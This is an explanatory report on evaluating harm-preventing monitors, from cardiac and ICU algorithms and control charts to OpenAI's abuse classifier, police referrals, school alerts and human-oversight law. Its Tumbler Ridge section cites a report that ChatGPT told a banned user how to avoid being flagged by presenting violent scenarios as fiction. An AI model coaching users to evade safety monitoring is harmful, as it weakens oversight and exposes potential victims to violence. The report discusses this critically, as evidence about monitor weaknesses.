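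Kenny and colleagues found 42 clinical studies, none of them randomised trials. Only five included a comparison with patients or periods without the algorithm. Most followed a single group of patients and tested accuracy by checking whether alerts came before hospital stays.

Their economic model has only two states, alive and dead, and works as follows:

1. Start with patients aged 60 who have an implanted device. Each month, 0.74% of those still alive die.
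2. Give the survivors hospital stays, which cost £3,758 each and briefly lower quality of life, and clinic visits at £169 each.
3. Add up costs and QALYs over the patients' lifetimes, counting those in later years for less (a discount of 3.5% a year).
4. Repeat the calculation with the algorithm. Add its price, the time spent on alerts and the extra visits, and change the rate of hospital stays. Leave the death rate as it was.

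The change in hospital stays is the crucial input. Kenny and colleagues had no usable figure for two of the algorithms, HeartInsight and CorVue, so they assumed no change.

| Algorithm | Assumed change in hospital stays | Evidence for it | Lifetime cost per patient, compared with no algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriageHF | 58% fewer | One study, then unpublished, at critical risk of bias | £9,048 less |
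| HeartLogic | 72% fewer | One study at serious risk of bias | Less (amount confidential) |
| HeartInsight | None | No usable comparison | £568 more |
| CorVue | None | No usable comparison | £37 more |

TriageHF and HeartLogic were dominant, meaning that they saved money and improved health. But the health gain was tiny, about 0.01 QALY per patient, because the model includes no deaths that the algorithms could prevent. At £20,000 per QALY, the lower of the assessment's two thresholds, TriageHF's health gain is worth about £200. The rest of its net benefit is the £9,048 saved, so the case for it depends almost entirely on whether it keeps patients out of hospital.

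Kenny and colleagues therefore also used a threshold analysis to calculate how much an algorithm would have to reduce hospital stays to pay for itself. Without an algorithm, hospital stays in the HeartInsight model cost £14,651 per patient over a lifetime, so preventing 4% of them covers the extra £568. CorVue, which comes free with the device, needs a reduction of about 1%. If alerts led to four times as many unscheduled visits, the required reductions would be 13% for HeartInsight and 9% for CorVue.

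According to the assessment, HeartLogic also needs a reduction of only a few percent, but this figure depends on a price withheld from the published version. NICE's *Heart failure algorithms for remote monitoring* (2024) lists a one-off charge of £3,650 per patient, with possible discounts for large orders. At full price, the software, alert reviews and extra visits would come to about £4,300, and hospital costs would have to fall by about 30% to cover them.

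The assessment also shows a limit of probabilistic sensitivity analysis, in which researchers run a model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. HeartLogic was cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY in 88% of the runs and TriageHF in 85%. When Kenny and colleagues stopped varying the death rate, both figures rose to 100%. That certainty is not credible, because the effects came from studies at serious or critical risk of bias. The random draws account for chance variation around an estimate, but not for errors that arise because patients with the algorithm differed from those without it. A separate analysis halved the assumed reductions in hospital stays, and both algorithms remained dominant. This is a better test of bias, although it still assumes a substantial effect.

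The May draft of NICE's *Algorithm-based remote monitoring of heart failure data* (2024) would have restricted HeartLogic and TriageHF to research. In July, NICE instead proposed them as options for routine use, and the final guidance in October kept that recommendation for people with heart failure, on condition that specialists review the alerts and act on them. HeartInsight stayed restricted to research. NICE rejected CorVue because it missed too many cases and raised too many false alerts, even though it was free and needed the smallest effect to pay for itself.

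NICE's announcement, *Heart failure patients to be remotely monitored by technology*, described the two recommended algorithms as "shown to cut hospitalisations by 50%". That claim is too strong because the evidence is a handful of non-randomised comparisons. In the guidance itself, NICE is more careful and asks for registry data to confirm how large the benefit is.

### Intensive care prediction in Korea

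The British model at least used studies of the algorithms in question. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, had no such study of deaths for their monitor, VC-MORS, a Korean system that scores intensive care patients from 0 to 100 for the risk of dying within six hours. They modelled a group of Koreans from age 19 until death, with states for ordinary life, a hospital ward, intensive care, recovery in hospital after intensive care, and death. In the model, the monitor operates only when someone enters intensive care. Korean insurance claims supplied most of the costs and the chances of moving between states.

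The effect on deaths came from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues took a hazard ratio of 0.85 from research on intensive care units staffed by specialist doctors and on units where remote specialists watch the patients. They applied it only to patients whom the monitor flags correctly:

risk of death with AI = sensitivity × (usual risk × 0.85) + (1 − sensitivity) × usual risk

With a sensitivity of 55.1%, the risk of death falls by 8.3% (0.551 × 0.15). For patients in their sixties, the model's monthly risk of death in intensive care drops from 34.6% to 31.8%. Restricting the effect to flagged patients is more cautious than applying it to everyone, but a specialist can examine and treat the patient, while an alert gives information to staff who are already at the bedside. The reviewed trials of AI and other computerised advice in intensive care rarely found lower mortality.

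On these assumptions, a QALY costs 8.37 million won (about $6,200), well below the Korean threshold of 40 million won. The average gain is 0.000074 QALY per person, or about 40 minutes in full health, because the model covers the whole population and few people reach monitored intensive care. The result's sensitivity to the software's price implies a gain of about 0.17 QALY, or two months in full health, per monitored admission, which is a large benefit to attribute to a risk score.

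The software price of 1.2 million won (about $890) per admission is an estimate from AITRICS, which makes the monitor and employs some of the study's authors, although the academic team kept control of the model and the claims data. The study also assigns no separate cost to false alerts, which staff have to check. This omission alone probably does not change the conclusion. If the effect on deaths were as large as assumed, the cost per admission could rise to 6.5 million won before the monitor exceeded the cost-effectiveness threshold.

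Lee and colleagues tested how much the result depended on each input and reported that the monitor's sensitivity, its price and the quality of life after discharge had the most influence. The effect on deaths is not among them because they varied it so little. They varied sensitivity from 34% to 77%, but the hazard ratio only from 0.83 to 0.89, which was the confidence interval from the staffing research. That interval reflects uncertainty about the effect of specialist doctors and doesn't account for how much the effect of an alert might differ from theirs.

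Separate scenarios with ratios of 0.90 and 0.95 stayed below the threshold. The limit is about 0.97, based on a rough calculation from the published figures, so the alerts would have to prevent about 3% of deaths among flagged patients to be cost-effective. None of these scenarios tested the most important possibility, a ratio of 1, which would mean the alerts had no effect. The monitor was cost-effective in 84% of the random simulations, which varied the ratio more widely but still centred on 0.85.

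Lee and colleagues state that their results are not direct evidence that the system reduces deaths. Their model is more useful for setting a target for a trial, which could test whether the alerts save more than 3% of flagged patients.

### Return on investment

Hospitals often ask the narrower question of whether a programme will bring in more money than it costs. In the preprint *Program Cost and Return on Investment of a Remote Patient Monitoring Program*, Zhang, Millet and colleagues (2025) studied this for 100 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure at NYU Langone Health in New York. Patients measured their blood pressure at home, and a nurse practitioner checked the readings every week without an AI system to sort them.

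return on investment = (revenue − cost) ÷ cost

The programme cost about $329 per patient over an average of four months. Just over half of that, $172, paid for the nurse practitioner's review of the data, and the blood pressure device cost $48. At the rates paid by Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, the hospital would receive $402 per patient, a return of 22.2%. The estimated return ranged from -11.1% to 93.3%, depending mainly on how long staff spent on each task.

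The calculation leaves out patients' health, so the return would be 22.2% whether the programme prevented many strokes or none. The insurer pays the $402 to the hospital, so it cancels out when the two are counted together. That leaves a cost of about $329 in staff time and equipment, and whether it was well spent depends on how much the patients' health improved.

Payment rules can make a more efficient monitor look worse. Medicare pays about $54 a month for collecting and interpreting a patient's data, but only if the work takes at least 30 minutes. Software that cut the work to ten minutes would lower the hospital's costs but could also make it lose that payment. Medicare pays for supplying the device only when a patient records at least 16 readings in a month, so the return rises with the number of patients who send that many readings, whether or not anyone's treatment changes.

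A hospital still needs these figures, because a programme that helps patients may close if it loses money. The figures show whether one organisation can afford the programme under current payment rules. An insurer or government deciding whether to pay for it needs the cost per QALY.

### What CHEERS-AI asks authors to report

Readers can tell that a hazard ratio was borrowed only if the authors disclose it. CHEERS, a checklist for reporting economic studies in health, first appeared in 2013, and many journals require authors to use it, according to Sagoo and Richardson (2024), in *Reporting standards for economic evaluations of artificial intelligence interventions*. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024) present a version for AI, CHEERS-AI, in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*. They developed it through three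 rounds of surveys, which began with 58 specialists and ended with 31. Its 38 items include all 28 from the general checklist, eight of them with added detail about AI, and ten new ones.

Among other things, authors should report:

- the version of the AI system, the technique it uses, and whether it is fixed or continues to change
- who uses it, how they interact with it and what else they need in order to use it
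- whether the system directs care or leaves the decision to the user
- whether the measured benefit is a health outcome, a diagnostic result or a process outcome
- what the authors assumed about benefits and harms, how plausible this is and what evidence supports it.

The last item matters most for monitors because it covers the step from a flag to a prevented harm. The version number also matters, since a result may no longer hold after an update changes the number of flags. When Elvidge and colleagues applied the checklist to nine published studies, they found five items that none of the studies had reported adequately.

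The checklist covers what a study should disclose, but completing it doesn't show that the study's assumptions are true. Lee and colleagues completed it and disclosed where the 0.85 came from and that their analysis includes no separate cost for false alerts. Readers can therefore recalculate the result with a smaller effect, but they still don't know which effect is right.

### When a model can stand in for a trial

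Nearly every economic study needs a model, because trials end after months or years while costs and benefits continue for a lifetime. If a trial has measured the effect in similar patients, with similar staff responding, a model can reasonably extend the result to later years or to a hospital with different prices. Using a model to estimate the effect itself is harder to justify.

Even then, a hospital can sometimes use a model to justify rejecting a monitor. Suppose the software for the hypothetical ward cost $1 million and nobody believed intervening could prevent more than one harm in ten. Each QALY gained would then cost at least $72,000, so a hospital willing to pay up to $50,000 per QALY could reject the monitor without waiting for a trial.

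A model is weaker grounds for adoption, even when the required effect is small. A monitor that needs to reduce hospital stays by only four percent may not reduce them at all. In the BEAT-HF trial, home monitoring did not reduce readmissions. Alerts can also lead to unnecessary treatment, a risk that Kenny and colleagues mention but leave out of their model. Provisional use is easier to defend if the monitor is cheap, unlikely to do harm and easy to withdraw, and if the hospital collects data that could show the monitor doesn't work.

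The larger the claimed effect, the fewer patients the missing trial would need. In the study behind the HeartLogic figures, patients had 0.39 hospital stays a year without the algorithm and 0.11 with it. If stays occurred independently of one another, a randomised trial would need about 50 patients per group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the effect were half as large, it would need about 260 per group. The real numbers would be higher because some patients return to hospital repeatedly, but the trial would still be small compared with those in the earlier sections. Detecting a 4% reduction would take about 25,000 patients per group. A model is therefore a poor substitute for a trial when the claimed benefit is as large as HeartLogic's, because a modest trial could confirm or refute it. Kenny and colleagues mention that a trial of HeartLogic with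 deaths as its main outcome is already under way.

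## Operating records and incident reports

Once a monitor is in use, its operator collects data on it every day without running a study. The log records what the monitor flagged, what reviewers decided and sometimes what happened next. These records can reveal that a monitor has stopped working, which a trial that ended years ago can't. They are much weaker evidence that the monitor prevents harm, because they describe only what happened with it in place and offer no comparison with what would have happened without it.

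### Drift and control charts

A monitor's accuracy can change even if its software doesn't. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical monitor that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure. It will always make some errors because blood pressure is partly unpredictable. But if the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, a patient's medication history no longer predicts the same thing, and the monitor makes more errors. The paper also cites a real model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission, based partly on their breathing rate and how they had arrived at the hospital. COVID-19 changed both, and the model's performance dropped.

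A control chart helps to separate such changes from ordinary variation. It plots a figure over time, with limits that the figure should rarely cross by chance. Suppose that reviewers check 500 flags a month and that 14% are normally true, as in the invented ward. The standard deviation of the monthly percentage is then:

√(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 500) = 0.0155, or 1.55 percentage points

The simplest type, a Shewhart chart, usually sets its limits three standard deviations from the normal value, here at 9.3% and 18.7%. It detects sudden, large changes well. But if the true rate falls to 11%, most monthly rates will stay within the limits, and the chart will take eight or nine months on average to raise an alarm.

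A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the monthly shortfalls:

new total = old total + (14 − this month's percentage) − 1.5, or zero if the result is negative

The 1.5 is half of the three-point drop that the hospital wants to detect, and subtracting it keeps slightly bad months from adding to the total. If the alarm level is 4 and the rate stays at 11%, the total rises to 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5, so the alarm comes in the third month. With these settings, neither chart would often raise a false alarm about a drop if the true rate stayed at 14%.

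An alarm shows that something has changed without identifying what it was. If dangerous patient-days on the ward became a quarter less common, the positive predictive value would fall from 14% to 11% even if the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend charting the monitor's inputs too, such as vital signs. Staff can do this immediately, while deaths and other outcomes may take months to appear in the records. A sudden rise in missing blood pressure readings, for instance, would suggest a fault in the data supply.

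### When successful treatment makes a monitor look wrong

As with the sepsis alerts described earlier, a correct flag can look false in the records if treatment prevents the event.

The table applies this to the invented ward, where the monitor flags 80 of 100 dangerous patient-days and raises 575 flags in total.

| Events prevented among the 80 true flags | Events left in the records | Recorded sensitivity | Recorded positive predictive value |
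|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 14% |
| 40 | 60 | 67% | 7% |
| All 80 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but it looks worse the more harm it helps prevent. Feng and colleagues call this problem treatment-related censoring and list it among the special difficulties of checking clinical AI. A control chart would raise an alarm about the monitor in the second row. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the model would learn that the patients staff had saved were never in danger.

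The number of events helps to distinguish a monitor that is succeeding from one that is deteriorating. If the monitor had deteriorated, it might catch 67 of 100 events. In the second row it catches 40 of 60, which is about the same sensitivity but with far fewer events. Fewer events could also mean that healthier patients were coming to the ward, so this check is only suggestive.

A hospital can also ask clinicians to judge a sample of flags using only the information available when each flag appeared. Their judgements will be imperfect, but they won't count a correct flag as false just because treatment worked. Counting every treated patient as a true case would be worse, because staff also treat people in response to false flags.

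### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including images made with AI, and offered it free to vetted organisations. It gives each image a risk score, which reviewers can use to decide what to check first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

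The 48% drop in flags and the rough doubling of the abusive share are one finding. Suppose the old tool flags 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive. If the new one finds the same 200 with 520 flags, the abusive share rises from 20% to 38%. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports the 48% as a reduction in false flags only, while the other reports describe a reduction in all flags. In this example, the UA.News version would leave 616 flags to review instead of 520, so an operator planning its staffing would need to know which version is right.

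Finding "roughly the same number" also doesn't show how many abusive images either tool misses. Both might catch 90% of them, or 40%. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company's experts review material only when a classifier flags it, so ordinary review records would leave out the missed images.

Partners that tried the classifier reported other figures:

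- At fal, a company that hosts AI image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images. That is about 1.4 reviews per true case, but it covers only the flags the classifier was surest about.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier's accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the 72%.
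- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a figure for sensitivity, but only for one kind of material.

These figures cover the second of the five links between a danger and an averted harm, whether the monitor flags the danger. They give only indirect evidence on the third, whether reviewers recognise the danger, because the reviewers' verdicts serve as the correct answers and nobody has tested those verdicts. The bans at invideo AI show that someone acted, but none of the figures shows whether an action protected a child.

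Outsiders have few ways to check the results. OpenAI points out that American law prohibits using abuse images to test AI models for weaknesses, so published operating data matter more here than in fields where researchers can assemble their own test sets. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that companies widely used child-safety classifiers but published almost nothing about how well they worked. OpenAI (2026) did publish a model card for its classifier, with sections on accuracy in live use, differences between demographic groups and known limitations.

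### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge case shows what an incident report can add to such figures. Eight months before a mass shooting, OpenAI banned a user without telling the police. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the user had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days and that about a dozen employees examined the flagged conversations. Some saw a possible real-world threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards for doing so, and the company's leaders decided not to report it.

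The flag and the review both happened, and the dispute is about the threshold for action. OpenAI required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" and has since lowered that threshold.

The lawsuits add less evidence than their number suggests. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company's leaders had overruled safety staff. The suit bases that claim on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), so the lawsuit and the newspaper report are not independent evidence for it.

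The original records could settle more. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the provincial attorney general's complaint that the company would not hand over the conversations. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). But in the victims' lawsuits, a US judge has ordered the release of the chat logs, with some redactions, on 8 December 2026 (*OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, Global News). The logs should help outsiders judge whether the threat looked credible and imminent at the time.

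The records and reports can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had called the police. Officers had already visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. A warning from OpenAI might have given them a reason to do more, or led only to another visit that changed nothing.

The Tumbler Ridge case also can't show whether a lower threshold for referral would be a good rule, because the rule would apply to everyone whose conversations look similar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's reviewers see 1,000 equally worrying users a year and that two of them will attack someone. If a police visit stops an attack half the time, referring all 1,000 would prevent one attack a year and send police to 998 people who would not have attacked anyone. If a visit stops one attack in 20, the same rule would prevent one attack a decade.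 The case is equally consistent with both success rates. It also became public because an attack followed, while users who worry reviewers but never attack anyone rarely make the news.

A single case can still expose a weakness. Global News cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the user, on the second account opened after the ban, how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If this is accurate, the ban led a dangerous user to learn how to avoid the monitor. This could look like an improvement in the company's statistics, which would show one account banned and no further flags.

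### Counting police referrals

OpenAI now refers many more users to the police. Mint, again citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year at the time of an internal meeting in summer 2025. Investigators at the meeting wanted far more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. The company made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that pace would be roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate.

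The comparison is rough because the earlier range comes from unnamed people, the later count comes from a company announcement, and the two may define a referral differently. OpenAI's criteria have changed, and its detection methods and number of users may have too, so the increase doesn't show that more users are planning violence.

It doesn't show that the public is safer either. Successful referrals create the same problem as successful treatment, since a visit that prevents an attack and a visit to someone harmless can both leave a record of a referral with no attack afterwards. To judge either the old rate or the new one, outsiders would need to know:

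- **The denominator.** How many users and conversations did the monitor scan, how many did it flag, and how many did reviewers consider referring?
- **False referrals.** In how many cases did the police find no credible threat?
- **Outcomes.** What did the police do, and what later happened to the people OpenAI referred and to those it considered but did not refer?
- **Harm from police visits.** How many visits led to injury, detention without charge or lasting distress? OpenAI itself has warned of the distress to young people and their families when police arrive unannounced.

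Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, or how many led to arrests or charges. The company wrote that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

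The Brazilian case might be an averted murder, but it doesn't help evaluate the 200 referrals. Those dates put the man's detention at around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter, when the 200 referrals were made. Companies also choose which examples to publicise, so two published cases can't show how often referrals succeed.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to any particular measures.

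### School alerts

Some American schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which used one such product, Gaggle. The records show what share of alerts turned out to be unimportant, a figure missing from OpenAI's announcement. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 alerts set off by homework.

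Staff therefore had to check nearly three alerts for each one they considered a real concern. That ratio is better than in many of the hospital studies, but whether it is acceptable depends on what happens to a pupil after a false alarm. A short talk with a counsellor harms a pupil much less than a police interview. The records also rely on the officials' own judgements. An independent audit could check those judgements by having other reviewers grade a random sample of the alerts without seeing the officials' decisions. The reviewers would also need to read a sample of unflagged messages to estimate how many pupils in trouble the software missed. The audit still would not show whether the alerts helped the pupils they identified.

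### What to log

Ordinary logs can support claims about workload, the share of flags that reviewers uphold, and how quickly staff act. They can support other claims only if the operator chooses to record the relevant data.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and the date of every change | Telling drift apart from a deliberate change |
| The score of every case, including unflagged ones | Comparing cases just above and just below the threshold, and estimating the effect of a new threshold on workload |
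| Verdicts on a random sample of unflagged cases | Estimating sensitivity |
| Each reviewer's decision, the reason for it and the time taken | Finding disagreements and signs of declining scrutiny |
| Who could act, what they did and when | Locating failures between review and action |
| Outcomes after a fixed period, for flagged and unflagged cases alike | Counting harms that followed a dismissed flag or no flag |
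| Harms caused by the response | Weighing needless actions against benefits |

Outcome data should come from outside the monitoring system where possible, as in the Colorado child-protection trial, which used hospital records. A chat company will often not learn what happened after a referral unless the police tell it, so it would need the police to agree to report back. It would also have to link accounts that belong to the same person. Otherwise, someone who returns after a ban will appear in the log as a closed case and an unrelated new user.

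Even a complete log can't show that monitoring averted harm without a comparison. An operator that plans to lower its threshold could get a comparison by making the change in randomly chosen regions first and recording the same outcomes in all regions. For rare events such as mass shootings, even a large company might wait many years for an answer. More frequent outcomes, such as arrests for violence or injuries during police visits, would give results sooner, though more referrals can themselves lead to more arrests.

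## What reporting guidelines, regulators and laws require

Operators decide what to log and which studies to run, unless a journal, a regulator or a law requires more. Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should disclose about a study they have done. Regulators and health services decide what a company has to show before it can sell a product or get paid for it. Laws on human oversight require organisations to let people supervise and overrule an AI system. A monitor could meet all of these requirements without anyone having shown that it prevents harm.

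### What researchers should report

Medical researchers have separate reporting guidelines for three kinds of AI study. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which the AI influences the care of real patients (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials and adds 14 items to the general checklist for trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*).

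| Guideline | Human role | Software version | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Who should use the system, and with what expertise | Version number | Any error analysis the researchers did |
| DECIDE-AI | How staff used the system and why they departed from its advice | Version, and any changes during the study | Errors, malfunctions and risks to patients |
| CONSORT-AI | What expertise users needed and how the output affected decisions | Version, and whether it changed during the trial | An error analysis, or the reason for not doing one |

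According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should state whether the condition is as common in their data as among the intended patients. They should also state whether the people who set the correct answers could see the AI's output, and what treatment patients received between the AI's result and the final diagnosis. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report any difference between how staff made decisions and what the protocol intended.

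DECIDE-AI covers reviewers in the most detail. Vasey and colleagues treat the staff who use a system as study participants, because users' experience can affect how well the system works. They make a comparison group optional, since early studies rarely have enough patients to establish a benefit. They leave out users' trust in the system because there is no agreed way to measure it, although they recognise that trust affects how much the system influences decisions.

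A paper can follow these guidelines while leaving important things untested. For example, researchers who did not study how users' performance changed with experience satisfy DECIDE-AI by saying so and explaining why. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the guideline does not show that a study's methods were good.

How well published studies comply with reporting guidelines depends on which studies are counted and how strictly they are judged. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale et al., 2024) found a median concordance of 90% across 65 trials. But the trials often failed to state the version of the algorithm, which a hospital needs to know to tell whether the product it is offered is the one that was tested. Reviews that cover all kinds of study are less favourable. *Artificial Intelligence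 Reporting Guidelines' Adherence in Nephrology* (2024) reports that most published clinical AI studies did not adequately follow the guidelines, and *AI in Healthcare* cites findings that only a fraction follow them fully.

Researchers filled in the copy of the STARD-AI checklist cited above for a study of an acoustic model, but they left blank the rows for sample size, error analysis, the study protocol and the auditing of outputs.

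### What companies must show before sale or payment

In the United States, the legal requirements depend largely on whether a monitor counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In 2022, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance excluded urgent alarms from the exemption, on the grounds that a clinician who must act at once has no time for such a review. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its policy on some software that offers a single recommendation.

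The exemption assumes that clinicians who can check the software's reasoning will do so and notice when it is wrong. The experiments on reviewers give little support for this. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, for example, explanations barely reduced the harm from a biased model.

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Accuracy tests on past records are often enough. Companies without a comparable product can use a route called De Novo, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical studies. None of these routes requires every company to show that patients live longer or suffer less harm. Under 510(k), performance can also decline slightly with each new product if each is compared with the one before, as can happen in non-inferiority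 trials.

FDA authorisation of a device does not oblige anyone to pay for it. Medicare, for example, decides separately whether to cover it, based on whether it is "reasonable and necessary". But hospitals usually buy ward monitors from their general budgets, so insurers may never ask for evidence that a particular product works.

In Britain, NICE has an *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*. It revised the framework in 2022 to cover AI. The framework sorts products into three tiers:

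- Tier A products save money or staff time and have no direct effect on patients' health.
- Tier B products help people to communicate about their health, record it or look after it.
- Tier C products diagnose or treat a condition, or influence how clinicians manage it.

An alert about a deteriorating patient belongs in tier C of NICE's framework, where NICE expects the most evidence. Companies should show the benefit they claim in a good-quality study, provide evidence from real use, and agree on a plan for tracking performance over time. The claimed benefit can be an end outcome such as survival, but it can also be better diagnostic accuracy or fewer hospital visits. The framework is guidance for companies and National Health Service buyers, not a law.

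NICE does not always wait for a randomised trial, as its recommendation of the heart failure algorithms TriageHF and HeartLogic shows.

### The duty of oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of AI as "high-risk", including uses in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How much oversight is necessary depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

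A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As Langer and colleagues summarise the article, the people in charge of oversight should be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
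- stop the system safely.

Few laws name automation bias, but the duty in this one concerns only awareness of it. A person can know about the bias and still show it, as the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did.

Under Article 14, how well oversight works also depends heavily on the buyer. A provider may supply a hospital with good controls and instructions, but the hospital may then give each reviewer too many flags to check. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

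No one has to comply with Article 14 yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that European safety law already covers. The original Act included medical devices in this second group. A chat company's monitor for violent threats probably falls outside both groups, unless the police use it or someone uses it on their behalf.

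The table shows which of the five links each instrument can leave untested.

| Instrument | What it asks for | What can remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | A full report of an accuracy study | Whether reviewers recognise the danger, whether anyone acts in time and whether action prevents harm |
| DECIDE-AI | A full report of early live use | Whether action prevents harm |
| CONSORT-AI | A full report of a randomised trial | Whether action prevents harm, if the trial measured only process outcomes |
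| FDA's 510(k) route | Equivalence to a product on sale | Everything after the flag |
| NICE's framework, tier C | Evidence of the claimed benefit | Whether action prevents harm, if the claim is about accuracy or efficiency |
| Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | Whether they catch its errors in practice, and whether that prevents harm |

### Checklists or tests of the overseers

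Organisations will need a way to show that they comply with Article 14, and standards bodies are still working on one. Langer and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, an auditor ticks off items such as "There is a stop button" or a statement that overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much. At the other, researchers test whether overseers catch and correct errors.

A checklist is inexpensive, and auditors can apply it the same way everywhere. It works well for things anyone can verify by looking, such as whether a stop button exists, but badly for judging whether people will use the button. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels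 of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, so an auditor who checked only for that authority would have approved the arrangement. But advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

Overseers can also have goals that conflict with their role. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system built to reduce discrimination than from one that was not. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, which would not have been visible in training records.

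Ordinary operating figures can't replace a test either. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS notes that this could reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgement. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases. A perfect overseer agrees with those 95 and objects to the other five. An overseer who objects to five cases at random also agrees 95% of the time, but on average catches only one error in 20. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs cases with known answers, such as the seeded cases described earlier.

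Tests also have practical problems. Langer and colleagues point out that small companies may not be able to afford the specialists who run them. For some risks, such as unfairness, experts disagree about the right answer, so nobody can simply count the errors that overseers miss. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

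A pass mark can also misjudge overseers by chance. Suppose a regulator requires each overseer to catch at least 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%. An overseer who catches 80% in the long run would fail about 39% of the time, while one who catches 60% would pass only 2% of the time. If the regulator lowered the mark to 21, the better overseer would pass 94% of the time, but the weaker one would pass 18% of the time. More test cases would distinguish them more reliably but would take more of their working time.

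*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This standard is more ambitious than a checklist or an error test. Overseers might meet it by taking over when the AI fails, by detecting its errors, or by working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The third way is the most demanding because overseers must also leave correct outputs alone.

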